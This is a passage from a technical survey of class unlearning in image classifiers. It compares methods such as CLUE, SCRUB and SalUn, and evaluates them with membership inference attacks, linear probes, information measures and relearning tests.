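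On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method took 4.4 seconds, while retraining took 2,871 seconds. The resulting network's accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 93.5% on the remaining classes, compared with 92.5% on the remaining classes for the retrained network. When the method used only 500 of the forgotten class's 5,000 images, accuracy was still 0% on that class and 93.4% on the others.

Like other edits to the final layer, this method leaves the original model's features unchanged, although Kim and colleagues describe the class as completely removed.

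### CLUE: treating the class as unfamiliar

CLUE, DELETE (Zhou and colleagues) and *RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) also use only images of the class to be forgotten. Sayyed and colleagues want the network to respond to the forgotten class as it would to images unlike any in its training data.

Sayyed and colleagues give the original model a forget image covered in heavy random noise and train the student to produce the same output for the clean image. In the published code, a smaller loss term lowers the scores for all classes together. Only the 1% of weights that matter most to the forget set can change. Training takes eight iterations for a vision transformer and five for ResNet-20. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, they report 68% lower power consumption and 90% lower latency than existing methods.

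The amount of noise affects both forgetting and retain accuracy. According to the *Supplementary Materials for CLUE*, a variance of 0.1 left 38.4% forget accuracy on CIFAR-100. A variance of 1.0 brought it to 0% but reduced retain accuracy on test images to 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for retraining. Drawing a variance between 0.5 and 1.0 for each image gave 0.2% forget accuracy and 80.8% retain accuracy.

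In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, CLUE has 2.0% forget accuracy and 95.9% retain accuracy, against 96.9% retain accuracy for retraining. These figures match a run that used 75% of the forget images. With all of them, forget accuracy was 0% and retain accuracy was 92.8%, about four points below retraining rather than one. ResNet-20 still classified 10.5% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images correctly.

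### What the missing images cost

The table shows results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class. The original models differ in quality, so each method is best compared with its own retrained network.

| Images used | Method | Network | Retain accuracy | Retrained | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Layer attack | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Forget | CovarNav | ResNet-18 | 89.0% | 86.5% | 0.03% |
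| Forget | CLUE, all forget images | Vision transformer | 92.8% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Some retained | UNSIR | ResNet-18 | 71.1% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Some retained | UNSIR | AllCNN | 73.9% | 85.9% | 0% |
| None | Gated knowledge transfer | AllCNN | 82.0% | 85.7% | 0% |
| None | Gated knowledge transfer | ResNet-9 | 56.8% | 85.6% | 0% |
| None | Two kinds of noise | AllCNN | 20.5% | 85.7% | 5.1% |

Class unlearning loses little accuracy without the retain set if the forget images are available. It loses more without the forget images, although methods that use less data are not always less accurate. On AllCNN, gated knowledge transfer came closer to retraining with no images than UNSIR did with 9,000, but it trained for up to 4,000 epochs, compared with two for UNSIR.

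Methods that work without images are also less dependable on other networks. When Sayyed and colleagues tested zero-shot unlearning on a vision transformer, retain accuracy on test images was 21.8% for CIFAR-10 but 78.6% for CIFAR-100. They do not specify which of Chundawat and colleagues' two methods they used. They also ran UNSIR without retained images, and its retain accuracy on ResNet-20 fell to about 12%, so it needs those images.

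### What synthetic images reveal about the model

Gated knowledge transfer trains without real images, but Chundawat and colleagues used real images to decide when to stop. Once the student matches the teacher on the retained classes, most of their remaining disagreement concerns the forgotten class, so the generator shifts towards producing images of that class. Images that pass the filter can still carry a little information about it. On MNIST, the student's forget accuracy rose sharply after about 250 epochs. The published results come from the saved version with the best retain accuracy among those with 0% forget accuracy. Measuring these accuracies requires real images, so an operator without them could not have selected that version this way.

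As a substitute, Chundawat and colleagues use synthetic test images made with DeepInversion, the inversion technique that CovarNav also builds on. On CIFAR-10 and another dataset, the student's accuracy on synthetic forget images began to rise at nearly the same epoch as its accuracy on real ones. This makes the method usable without data, at least with AllCNN. It also means the original model holds enough information about the class to produce a working test set even after all the real images have been deleted.

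They also used inversion to check the result. In 12 attempts to reconstruct the digit 0, the original network produced circle-like shapes, while the student and a retrained network produced only random patterns. This is encouraging, but the attack relies on the score for "0", so it can miss information in the hidden layers that no longer affects that score. DeepInversion would be a harder test of the student.

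Chundawat and colleagues write that privacy law requires companies to delete personal data and anything derived from it. By that standard, an operator who unlearns a person's face this way would also have to delete the teacher, the generator and any synthetic portraits used to decide when to stop.

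## Membership attacks on the model's outputs

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether particular data was in its training set. It works because networks usually have a lower loss on images they trained on than on new ones. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes a simple form in which the attacker computes the loss for equal numbers of images from two groups, then trains a logistic regression model to tell the groups apart from their losses. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

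To test unlearning, researchers run the attack on forget images and images the model never saw. Kurmanji and colleagues consider the attack defeated when the attacker can't tell the two groups apart. This criterion makes sense for forgetting 100 scattered cat photographs, because an unusually low loss on them would suggest that the model remembers them.

### Why confidence reveals little about a missing class

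A common version of the attack uses the probability the model gives to an image's label. The attacker trains a classifier on these probabilities to separate retained training images from retained test images, then applies it to the forget set. The score is the share of forget images that the classifier classifies as unseen.

After a model unlearns automobiles, it assigns a probability close to zero to the automobile class for every automobile photograph, whether or not it trained on that photograph. The attack's classifier therefore labels nearly all of them as unseen. Changing one number in the final layer, as in Zheng and colleagues' BiasShift, would have the same effect.

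In *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025) applied this attack to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing each of the ten classes in turn. The original network averaged 0.02% and the retrained one 100%. Most unlearning methods scored between 94% and 100%, although their outputs on forgotten images differ widely.

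A model can score high on a membership attack and still recognise the class it was meant to forget. *CUFG* (2025) reports that a network fine-tuned on the retain set labelled 68% of the forget images correctly, yet the attack classified 87% of the forget images as unseen.

The ideal score also need not be 0%, 50% or 100%. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) reports attack scores from an experiment that removed two CIFAR-10 classes: 91.1% for the original network, 29.6% for the retrained one and 0.04% for SalUn. The score is the share of forget images that the attack judged to be training data. The attack was wrong about almost a third of these images in the retrained network, which was never trained on either class, perhaps because a network that confidently labels an automobile "truck" produces outputs much like those for a training image. SalUn's score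 is far below the retrained network's, and an attacker could use that difference, even though the score looks excellent on its own.

### U-LiRA: a separate test for each image

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns some of its training images, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those forget images or an image the model never saw. The attacker, who also has the unlearned model and knows the training and unlearning methods, must guess which kind of image the challenger chose.

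If unlearning is perfect, no attacker can exceed 50% accuracy. For a method that meets the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) bounds the best attacker's accuracy by $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\varepsilon} + \delta$, which is about 55% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. An accuracy near 50% is good evidence of unlearning only if the attack is close to the best possible one.

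Most attacks in the unlearning literature apply one rule to every image. Hayes and colleagues consider this a weakness because some images are much harder to learn than others. A blurred photo of a dog might have a high loss even if the model trained on it, and a clear one might have a low loss even if it didn't. Their attack, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each image by training shadow models, which imitate the model under attack.

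1. Train many shadow models on datasets that include the image, then make each of them unlearn it.
2. Train others without the image.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each model gives to the image's true label and convert it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the values from each group. Call their means and variances $\mu_u, \sigma_u^2$ for the unlearned models and $\mu_r, \sigma_r^2$ for the retrained ones.
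5. Compute the same value $o$ for the model under attack and compare how likely it is under each distribution:

$$P(\text{unlearned}) = \frac{N(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{N(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + N(o;\, \mu_r, \sigma_r^2)}$$

Suppose the values for one dog photograph average 2 in the unlearned shadow models and 0 in the retrained ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. If the model under attack gives the dog class a probability of 83% for this photograph, $o$ is about 1.6. The formula then gives a 77% chance that the model trained on the photograph and unlearned it.

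Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each with 200 images from a single class. Every image had 128 shadow models of each kind. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simpler attack were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or Jia and colleagues' sparsity method, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler attack's, so the simpler attack understated how much the models still leaked.

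U-LiRA can fail too. In an artificial example where the values for unlearned models formed two peaks, it was about 58% accurate, while a version that didn't assume a normal distribution was nearly 80% accurate. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* presents another attack, RULI, which is meant to measure both how well a method makes a model forget and how much it reduces privacy.

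### CMIA: looking at the nearest class

After a whole class is unlearned, an attacker may care more about whether the class was ever in the training data than about single images. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) calls this class membership privacy. With a face recogniser, the attacker would be trying to learn whether a given person was once enrolled.

Wang and two colleagues devised the class membership inference attack (CMIA). They first called it MIA-NN and later made it the central test in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*. The attack is set up as a game in which a challenger either trains a model without automobiles or trains one with them and then unlearns them. The attacker has to work out which happened from the model's outputs.

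1. Choose the retained class closest to the suspected one. For automobile this is truck, the label that retrained models give most automobile photographs.
2. Record the truck logit for test images of all the retained classes, and train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate trucks from the rest. With only one number per image, this amounts to choosing a cut-off.
3. Apply the classifier to test images of automobiles and record the share that it judges to be trucks.
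4. Compare that share with the share for retrained models. A large gap suggests that the model once trained on automobiles.

Suppose real trucks have truck logits of about 9 and other retained images have truck logits of about 0, so the cut-off is near 4.5. A retrained network might give a photograph of an automobile a truck logit of 7, which is above the cut-off. An unlearned network might give the same photograph a logit of 3 for truck, which is below the cut-off, and 1 for every other class. Both networks label the photograph "truck", so accuracy would not distinguish them.

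The table compares the three attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The first column of results is an average over the ten classes.

| Network | Usual attack: judged unseen | CMIA: automobiles judged to be trucks | U-LiRA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 90.10% | 50% is ideal |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 96.53% | 76.65% | 72.57% |
| SCRUB | 85.01% | 9.74% | 71.91% |
| SalUn | 96.33% | 6.51% | 97.50% |
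| TREW | 97.65% | 83.63% | 71.12% |

SalUn and TREW scored about the same under the usual attack but very differently under CMIA. The pattern held for other classes. Averaged over all ten classes, the CMIA score was 95.3% for retrained networks, 95.8% for TREW, 10.2% for SCRUB and 9.6% for SalUn.

The attacker doesn't need the original training data. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the original model on one half of CIFAR-10 and let the attacker train a single reference model on the other half. The reference scored 83.1%, compared with 86.1% for TREW, 66.8% for retain-only fine-tuning, 9.4% for SCRUB and 2.1% for SalUn. With only one reference model, the attacker can't tell how much retrained scores normally vary, so the result for fine-tuning is ambiguous, but SCRUB and SalUn are easy to pick out.

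Wang and colleagues also removed CIFAR-100 classes one after another with TREW. The average CMIA score fell from 96.3% after one class to 92.3% after five and 87.1% after ten. They attribute this to errors that build up with each removal. They don't report scores for networks retrained without the same classes, so some of the fall could also come from the choice of classes.

### How far to trust these results

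Wang and colleagues describe higher CMIA scores as better, but a score above the retrained network's is also a mismatch. At its strongest tilt, TREW scored higher than the retrained network, and an attacker who knew the retrained network's score could notice that too.

The scores also depend on how the test is set up. The first version of CMIA used the truck probability instead of the logit. By that measure, about 80% of automobiles looked like trucks after Boundary Unlearning and 6% after Kodge and colleagues' projection method. The later figures were 21.5% and 52%, which reverses the order of the two methods. The change of measure may explain some of the reversal, since a low truck logit can give a high truck probability when the other logits are even lower. The settings of the unlearning methods may also have changed.

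TREW and CMIA come from the same team and rest on the same observation, that retrained models favour the nearest class. TREW's good CMIA score is therefore partly due to this overlap. U-LiRA is a more independent check, and on it TREW leads SCRUB by less than one percentage point. The best U-LiRA result was 67.72%, for the variant of TREW that trains only two layers. No method came near 50%, so even the best left a detectable difference from retraining.

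These U-LiRA figures are also rougher than those from Hayes and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used three unlearned and three retrained shadow models, while Hayes and colleagues used 128 of each for every image. Wang and colleagues also changed the attack's task to deciding whether a prediction came from an unlearned or a retrained model. Three models give a poor estimate of how much networks vary, so a difference of one or two points means little. The 26-point gap between SalUn and TREW is harder to dismiss. More shadow models might well make the attack stronger, which would move every method's figure further from 50%.

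The attacks can give different results for the same network. SCRUB is close to the best under U-LiRA but close to the worst under CMIA. Passing either attack also doesn't guarantee anything about the hidden layers. An operator could probably raise a low CMIA score by adding part of the automobile weight vector to the truck weight vector, which would make automobiles look more like trucks without changing any features.

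Failing CMIA matters most when the removal itself is sensitive, as when a person's face is deleted. It matters less when an operator is removing a faulty label or a capability, since the operator doesn't need to hide that the class once existed.

### Comparing the model before and after

Unlearning can also weaken the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA's membership signal was stronger after NegGrad+ for nearly 70% of the retained images they examined, and after SCRUB or the sparsity method for more than half. They think this may happen because many methods train further on the retain set, which can make the model overfit to it.

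An attacker who has queried the model both before and after unlearning can learn more. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, point out that people who request deletion may have this access, since they may want to check that it worked. Their attack measures how much the probability of an image's true label changes:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

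Both versions of the model should give nearly the same probability to a retained image they have memorised, say 0.99 and 0.98. For an image that neither version trained on, the probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.55. The attacker uses shadow models to estimate how the probability usually changes for each kind of image, then decides which kind a new image resembles more.

Xue and colleagues retrained a model without 5% of its training data. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack distinguished retained from unseen images with 93.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.2% using only the original model's confidence and 85.8% using only the retrained model's.

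Some of that success may come from an unusually unstable network. Retraining without 5% of the data reduced its accuracy on validation images from 81.3% to 67.1%, far more than the missing images should cause, and this would exaggerate the changes on unseen images. But the advantage also appeared on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy hardly fell and the attack was right 82.1% of the time, compared with about 70% for either model alone. Adding noise during training (differential privacy) brought the attack's success rate close to chance but lowered the model's accuracy by at least 32 points.

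*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) presents TC-UMIA, an attack that classifies images as forget, retained or unseen. It gives a small neural network the probabilities of an image's true label before and after unlearning, or their sum and difference. Retained images tend to have high probabilities both times, forget images tend to have lower probabilities after unlearning, and unseen images start with lower ones. With retraining as the unlearning method and ResNet-18 as the model, the overall score was 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and 92.5% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 33% for guessing.

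They also measured the share of retained CIFAR-10 images that attacks identified as training data. An older attack on a single model identified 80.3% before retraining and about 91% after, or 93% in another table of the same paper. TC-UMIA identified 96.1%. These percentages leave out unseen images wrongly identified as training data, so they may overstate the added risk. Of the three defences Fu and colleagues tried, dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

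Xue and colleagues removed a share of the training data rather than a class, and Fu and colleagues designed their attack around removing a random 1% of images. It is therefore still unclear how much removing a whole class exposes the retained images. The removal itself would certainly be exposed, even if the model were retrained from scratch, because anyone who queried the model before and after the removal with photographs of automobiles would see the automobile probability disappear.

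## Whether the class survives in the hidden layers

Accuracy and membership attacks depend on the model's outputs, which leave out most of what the network computes. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 turns 512 features into ten logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. *Erased, but Not Gone* builds a proof on this. Take a retrained network with final-layer weights $W$, choose a non-zero vector $z_0$ for which $Wz_0 = 0$, and add it to the features of every cat photograph:

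$$W(\phi(x) + z_0) = W\phi(x)$$

The outputs are exactly those of the retrained network, so a user who sees only outputs can't tell whether the hidden layers still distinguish cats. Someone with the weights can, and if $z_0$ is long enough, they can pick out the cats with one new weight vector pointing along it.

### Probing the features

A researcher can use a linear probe to look for a class that the model no longer predicts. The researcher discards the final layer, freezes all the others and trains a new final layer on images of every class with their true labels. If the new layer recognises the forgotten class, such as cats, the old features still distinguish it.

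Gao and colleagues probed a CIFAR-10 network repeatedly while random relabelling removed the airplane class. The network's own accuracy on airplanes fell to almost zero within the first few iterations, but the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout. Averaged over their single-class experiments, probes recognised 92.5% of forgotten test images after random relabelling, compared with 94.0% in the original network.

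*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* describes a harder version of the test, in which the new final layer is trained on only 2% of the training data, about 1,000 images. The model with this new layer still correctly classified more than 82% of the forgotten class's images after unlearning with random relabelling, SalUn or the incompetent teacher.

### What a network that never saw the class can do

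These figures do not necessarily show that the network retains the class, because the probe is itself trained on labelled cats. It can identify cats if the network's features differ between cats and everything else, and some combination of features learned from dogs, deer and horses may be enough to separate them.

Gao and colleagues probed retrained networks and found that, on CIFAR-10, the probe recognised 77.4% of images from a class the network had never seen. They attribute this to learned features transferring to new classes. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), which studies models trained jointly by parties holding different parts of the data, likewise rejects raw probe accuracy as a measure of whether a class survives. It uses a gap that is positive only when the probe recovers more than the natural class structure of visual features would explain.

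The relevant baseline is therefore the retrained network, not the 10% expected from guessing. The table gives the share of forgotten test images that Gao and colleagues' probes labelled correctly. The "nearest centre" column uses a simpler rule that assigns each image to the class with the closest average features.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, one class, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes |
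|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random relabelling | 92.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 93.7% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 55.3% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 52.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

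The probe scores above chance on every method in the table, so all of them fail if chance is the standard. When the standard is a retrained network, SCRUB and NegGrad+ pass on CIFAR-10, while random relabelling and SalUn score 15 points above the retrained network. On CIFAR-100, with one of the hundred classes forgotten, every unlearned network scores below the retrained one, so the probe gives no evidence of leftover knowledge.

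The gap between unlearned and retrained networks reappears when more classes are removed. The ten CIFAR-100 classes make up two whole families of related classes, so a retrained network has no closely related classes to learn from. With 20 Tiny ImageNet classes removed, probes recovered at least 24 points more from every unlearned network in the table than from the retrained one, a gap that feature transfer cannot explain.

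A probe can often separate the missing class using a retrained network's features, but the nearest-centre results show that the class's images don't cluster tightly around their own average. After SalUn, images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still form a tight cluster, much as they do in the original network.

The training target may explain why so much information about the forgotten class remains after unlearning with random labels. Random labels push the predictions for cats towards a uniform distribution, while the predictions for dogs have to stay confident. The network can produce both outputs only if its features still distinguish cats from dogs, so this training favours features that detect cats.

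Probe accuracy also has a weakness that comparison with a retrained network doesn't remove. It measures how many cats the probe recognizes, but not how many dogs it mislabels as cats. In the retrained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94.7% to 90.5% when the probe replaced the network's own final layer. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from assigning the missing label too often, which might also help explain why the retrained CIFAR-100 network scored higher than the original. Probe accuracy also depends on how the probe is trained. The retrained network's figure on CIFAR-10 was 77.4% for Gao and colleagues, 45.1% in *Erased, but Not Gone* and at most 41% with the 2% sample, so a score means little without a retrained network probed in the same way.

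Gao and colleagues respond to the transfer problem by aiming for lower probe accuracy on the forgotten class than a retrained network gives. During unlearning, they fix each final-layer weight vector to the average features of its class, so that the method can't just shift the final layer away from the forgotten class. With UNSIR, this lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 31.2%, with 91.8% retain accuracy. They describe the results as consistently below retraining, but their table has exceptions. With random relabelling, the probe still classified 85.7% of forgotten images correctly, and the network itself classified 80.7% correctly. Scoring below the retrained network may suit an operator who wants to remove a capability, but not one who wants a model that looks as if it had never seen the class, because the score still differs from a retrained network's.

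### Measuring the information layer by layer

A linear probe tests only what a linear rule can extract from the last set of features. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* proposes the Information Difference Index (IDI), which examines layers at several depths and allows non-linear rules. IDI uses mutual information, which here measures how much knowing a layer's activations $Z_\ell$ reduces uncertainty about a label $Y$ that is 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others.

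Nobody can compute this directly for thousands of activations, so the researchers train networks to estimate it. For a batch of $K$ images with activations $z_k$ and labels $y_k$, they maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp\big(f(z_k)^\top g(y_k)\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(f(z_k)^\top g(y_j)\big)}$$

The function $g$ has one trainable vector for each of the two labels. To build $f$, the researchers reset all the layers after $\ell$ to random weights, add a small output layer and train the result. The layers up to $\ell$ stay frozen.

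Suppose half of the batch belongs to the forgotten class. If $f$ separates the two halves perfectly, the score for the right label is much larger than the score for the wrong one, each fraction is close to 2, and the estimate is close to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. If the activations carry no information about the label, both labels get the same score, each fraction is 1, and the estimate is 0.

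Feature transfer affects this measure even more than it affects a probe. At an early layer, $f$ is almost a complete new network learning to recognise cats from edges and colours, and it can succeed whether or not the frozen layers ever saw a cat. The IDI therefore subtracts the retrained network's information at each layer. With superscripts u, r and o for the unlearned, retrained and original networks,

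$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big(I(Z_\ell^{u};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I(Z_\ell^{o};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big)}$$

A score of 0 matches the retrained network, 1 matches the original, and a negative score means less information than retraining leaves.

For example, suppose the estimates at three depths are 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64 for the original network, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.45 for the retrained one, and 0.68, 0.64 and 0.57 for the unlearned one. The unlearned network has 95% of the original's total, but this makes unlearning look less effective than it was, because even the retrained network has 87%. The IDI is 0.17/0.26, or 0.65, so unlearning removed about a third of what retraining would have removed.

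The next table gives the published scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. Every network in it labelled at most 2.5% of the forgotten training images correctly, except SalUn's ImageNet network, which labelled 10.3% correctly.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent teacher | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Random relabelling | 0.83 | 1.00 |
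| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The incompetent teacher, which trains towards nearly uniform outputs, leaves the network with slightly more information about the class than it had originally. This fits the idea that the network must keep detecting the class to meet such targets. SCRUB matches retraining on CIFAR-10 but keeps half of the removable information on ImageNet.

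To show that output tests miss this, the researchers trained only the final layer to copy the original network's masked outputs, which took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Among the six methods they compared, this method came closest to the retrained network in a membership attack and second closest in output probabilities. Its IDI must be 1 because the features never change.

They also tested how many of the later layers an edit has to change. Retraining the last five layers of the CIFAR-10 network from random weights, with the earlier ones frozen, gave an IDI of 0.53. Retraining the last ten gave an IDI of −0.35 and test accuracy two points lower than full retraining.

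COLA, the researchers' own method, first trains the features so that images of the same retained class cluster tightly, which pushes forgotten images into those clusters. It then trains the whole network on the retain set. COLA has the best scores in the table, but the researchers also designed the measure. The test with a new final layer supports these scores, since accuracy on the forgotten class stayed about as low as in the retrained network.

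The sum over layers can hide problems, because too much information at one depth can cancel out too little at another. The index also needs a retrained network, and operators use unlearning to avoid retraining. The researchers suggest using another unlearned network as the reference, but a score of zero then means only that the two networks are alike.

### Selectivity and similarity

Low information about the forgotten class is no achievement if the network has lost everything else too. Hatami and colleagues combine the two in a selectivity score for each layer:

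$$\text{Selectivity}_\ell = \big(\text{AUC}^{o}_\ell - \text{AUC}^{u}_\ell\big) - \big(\text{ACC}^{o}_\ell - \text{ACC}^{u}_\ell\big)$$

AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random forgotten image a higher "forgotten" score than a random retained one, so guessing gives 50%. Unlike accuracy on the forgotten class alone, it falls when the probe mistakes retained images for forgotten ones. ACC is a second probe's accuracy at telling the retained classes apart. If unlearning lowers AUC from 99% to 91% and ACC from 90% to 87%, selectivity is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Masking an output changes no features, so its selectivity is zero.

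This score is the basis for their finding, mentioned earlier, that existing methods forget with little or no selectivity. The test removed cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and some methods scored below zero. DAMP, their projection method, scored much higher and came closer to the retrained network's score.

However, the formula measures change from the original network, so it doesn't account for transfer by itself. If the retrained network's AUC were 93%, the drop to 91% in the example would already be too large. The target has to be the retrained network's own selectivity, so a higher score isn't always better.

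Hatami and colleagues also compare networks using representational dissimilarity matrices, which record how differently a layer responds to each pair of images. If the forgotten class still forms a distinct group, its images appear as a block in the matrix. They subtract the retrained network's matrix to remove any block that transfer alone would produce. After unlearning frogs, existing methods either kept more of the frog block than retraining did or distorted the relations among deer, dogs, horses and ships. DAMP's matrix was closer to the retrained network's. Their bias plots support this result, since DAMP, unlike several other methods, doesn't rely on a lower bias. But each matrix comes from a single network, and two retrained networks also differ from each other.

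*Erased, but Not Gone* deals with that variation by training ten retrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and using the spread among them as the yardstick. Its main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $a_{ij}$ be the dot product of one network's features for images $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the same for the other network. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}}$$

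CKA is 1 when both networks have the same pattern of similarities between images, even if they number their features differently.

On the forgotten images, pairs of retrained networks mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods scored well below that, from 0.02 for UNSIR to 0.63 for two versions of POUR, a method that works directly on the features. The transfer objection doesn't apply to this mismatch, because the comparison already uses retrained networks.

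A low CKA score doesn't necessarily mean that the class survives, though. SCRUB scored 0.52, lower than the untouched original at 0.58, yet a probe recovered hardly more from it than from the retrained network. POUR-P, which only projects the final features, had almost the highest similarity among the unlearned networks and the highest probe accuracy, 83.4%. The two measures can differ because this CKA score is computed only on forgotten images, so it captures how cat photographs relate to one another but not whether the network separates them from dogs.

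### How quickly the class comes back

Relearning tests ask how much training an unlearned network needs to recognise the class again. Chundawat and colleagues, who developed the zero-shot methods, proposed the Anamnesis Index for this purpose. It counts the training steps each network needs to get within a chosen margin of the original network's accuracy on the forgotten class:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{\text{steps needed by the unlearned network}}{\text{steps needed by the retrained network}}$$

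The ideal value of the index is 1. If the unlearned network needs 10 steps to relearn the class and the retrained one needs 40 to learn it, the index is 10/40, or 0.25, which suggests leftover knowledge. Unlike an absolute relearning time, this ratio accounts for feature transfer, because a retrained network with useful features will also learn the class quickly.

*Erased, but Not Gone* allows a similar comparison. The researchers fine-tuned each network on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of that class's test images.

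| Network | Probe accuracy before relearning | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Networks unlearned with SSD and POUR-D relearned the class in roughly a third to four fifths of the time that retrained networks needed, and they kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. This is good evidence that some information about the class survived unlearning, although it comes from only five successful runs.

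SCRUB's ratio of about 0.1 would be the most alarming, but its retain accuracy of 0% suggests that the network had simply started giving every image the forgotten label. The Amnesiac network never relearned the class, even though a probe could easily find it. Relearning time therefore depends on the state of the final layer and the network's stability, as well as the features. Replacing the final layer before the test would remove some of that confusion.

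A class can also come back when nobody is trying to restore it. Hatami and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another from their small network. Random relabelling first brought accuracy on airplanes to 0%. After the next round, which removed automobiles, accuracy was 0% on automobiles but 44.5% on the two classes together, so the network must have recognised about 89% of airplanes again. The same happened with SalUn. Fine-tuning on the retain set with a new final layer kept both classes at 0%, which suggests that the recovery was not caused by airplane photographs returning to the training data in the second round. That round may have revived the airplane output by labelling some automobiles "airplane" while the network still had its airplane features.

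How easily a forgotten class can be restored also depends on the class. *Source-Free Class Relearning*, whose attack needs only synthetic images, found that forgotten classes differed clearly in how well the attack restored them and in how well a separate linear probe could detect them.

### The Reminiscence Attack

*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* uses relearning speed as a privacy attack. The attacker has an unlearned network and some images of a class it may have been trained on. To find out whether it was, the attacker fine-tunes the network on those images and measures how quickly it learns them, averaging over several learning rates. A network tends to learn a class faster if it was trained on that class before.

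The researchers compared each unlearned class with five others that had never been in the training data. This design answers the transfer objection, since general visual features help the network represent all six. Against retrained networks, the attack was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right more than 80% of the time against random relabelling, SalUn and Boundary Unlearning, both for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes and for ResNet-18 trained on all 100 classes. It was right between 60% and 71% of the time against gradient ascent, SCRUB and the sparsity penalty. Each figure comes from a small number of classes, so differences of a few points mean little.

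Across methods, the attack was more accurate when the arrangement of the unlearned network's features differed more from that of the retrained network's (a correlation of 0.88). The researchers suggest that relabelling does badly because it mainly changes weights near the output. Their own unlearning method trains the features of forgotten images to be perpendicular to their original values, then fine-tunes on the retain set. It reduced the attack's accuracy to between 50% and 53%.

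The evidence that the class survives random relabelling and SalUn holds even after allowing for transfer. Both methods score higher than the retrained network on CIFAR-10 probes, mutual information and this attack, and these measures differ enough that a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. SCRUB is harder to judge because it resembles the retrained network on CIFAR-10 probes and the IDI, but differs from it on ImageNet, after many classes are removed, and under the Reminiscence Attack. Claims that a class survives are weakest when they rest only on a high probe score, especially for one class among a hundred.

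An operator can also get a baseline without retraining by comparing the forgotten class with new classes. Hatami and colleagues use a similar comparison, but they expect an unlearned network to keep more low-level knowledge of a forgotten class than of a new one, because it has already learned the forgotten class's simple patterns. A network retrained without the class would not have this extra knowledge, so allowing it sets a lower standard than matching a model that never saw the class.

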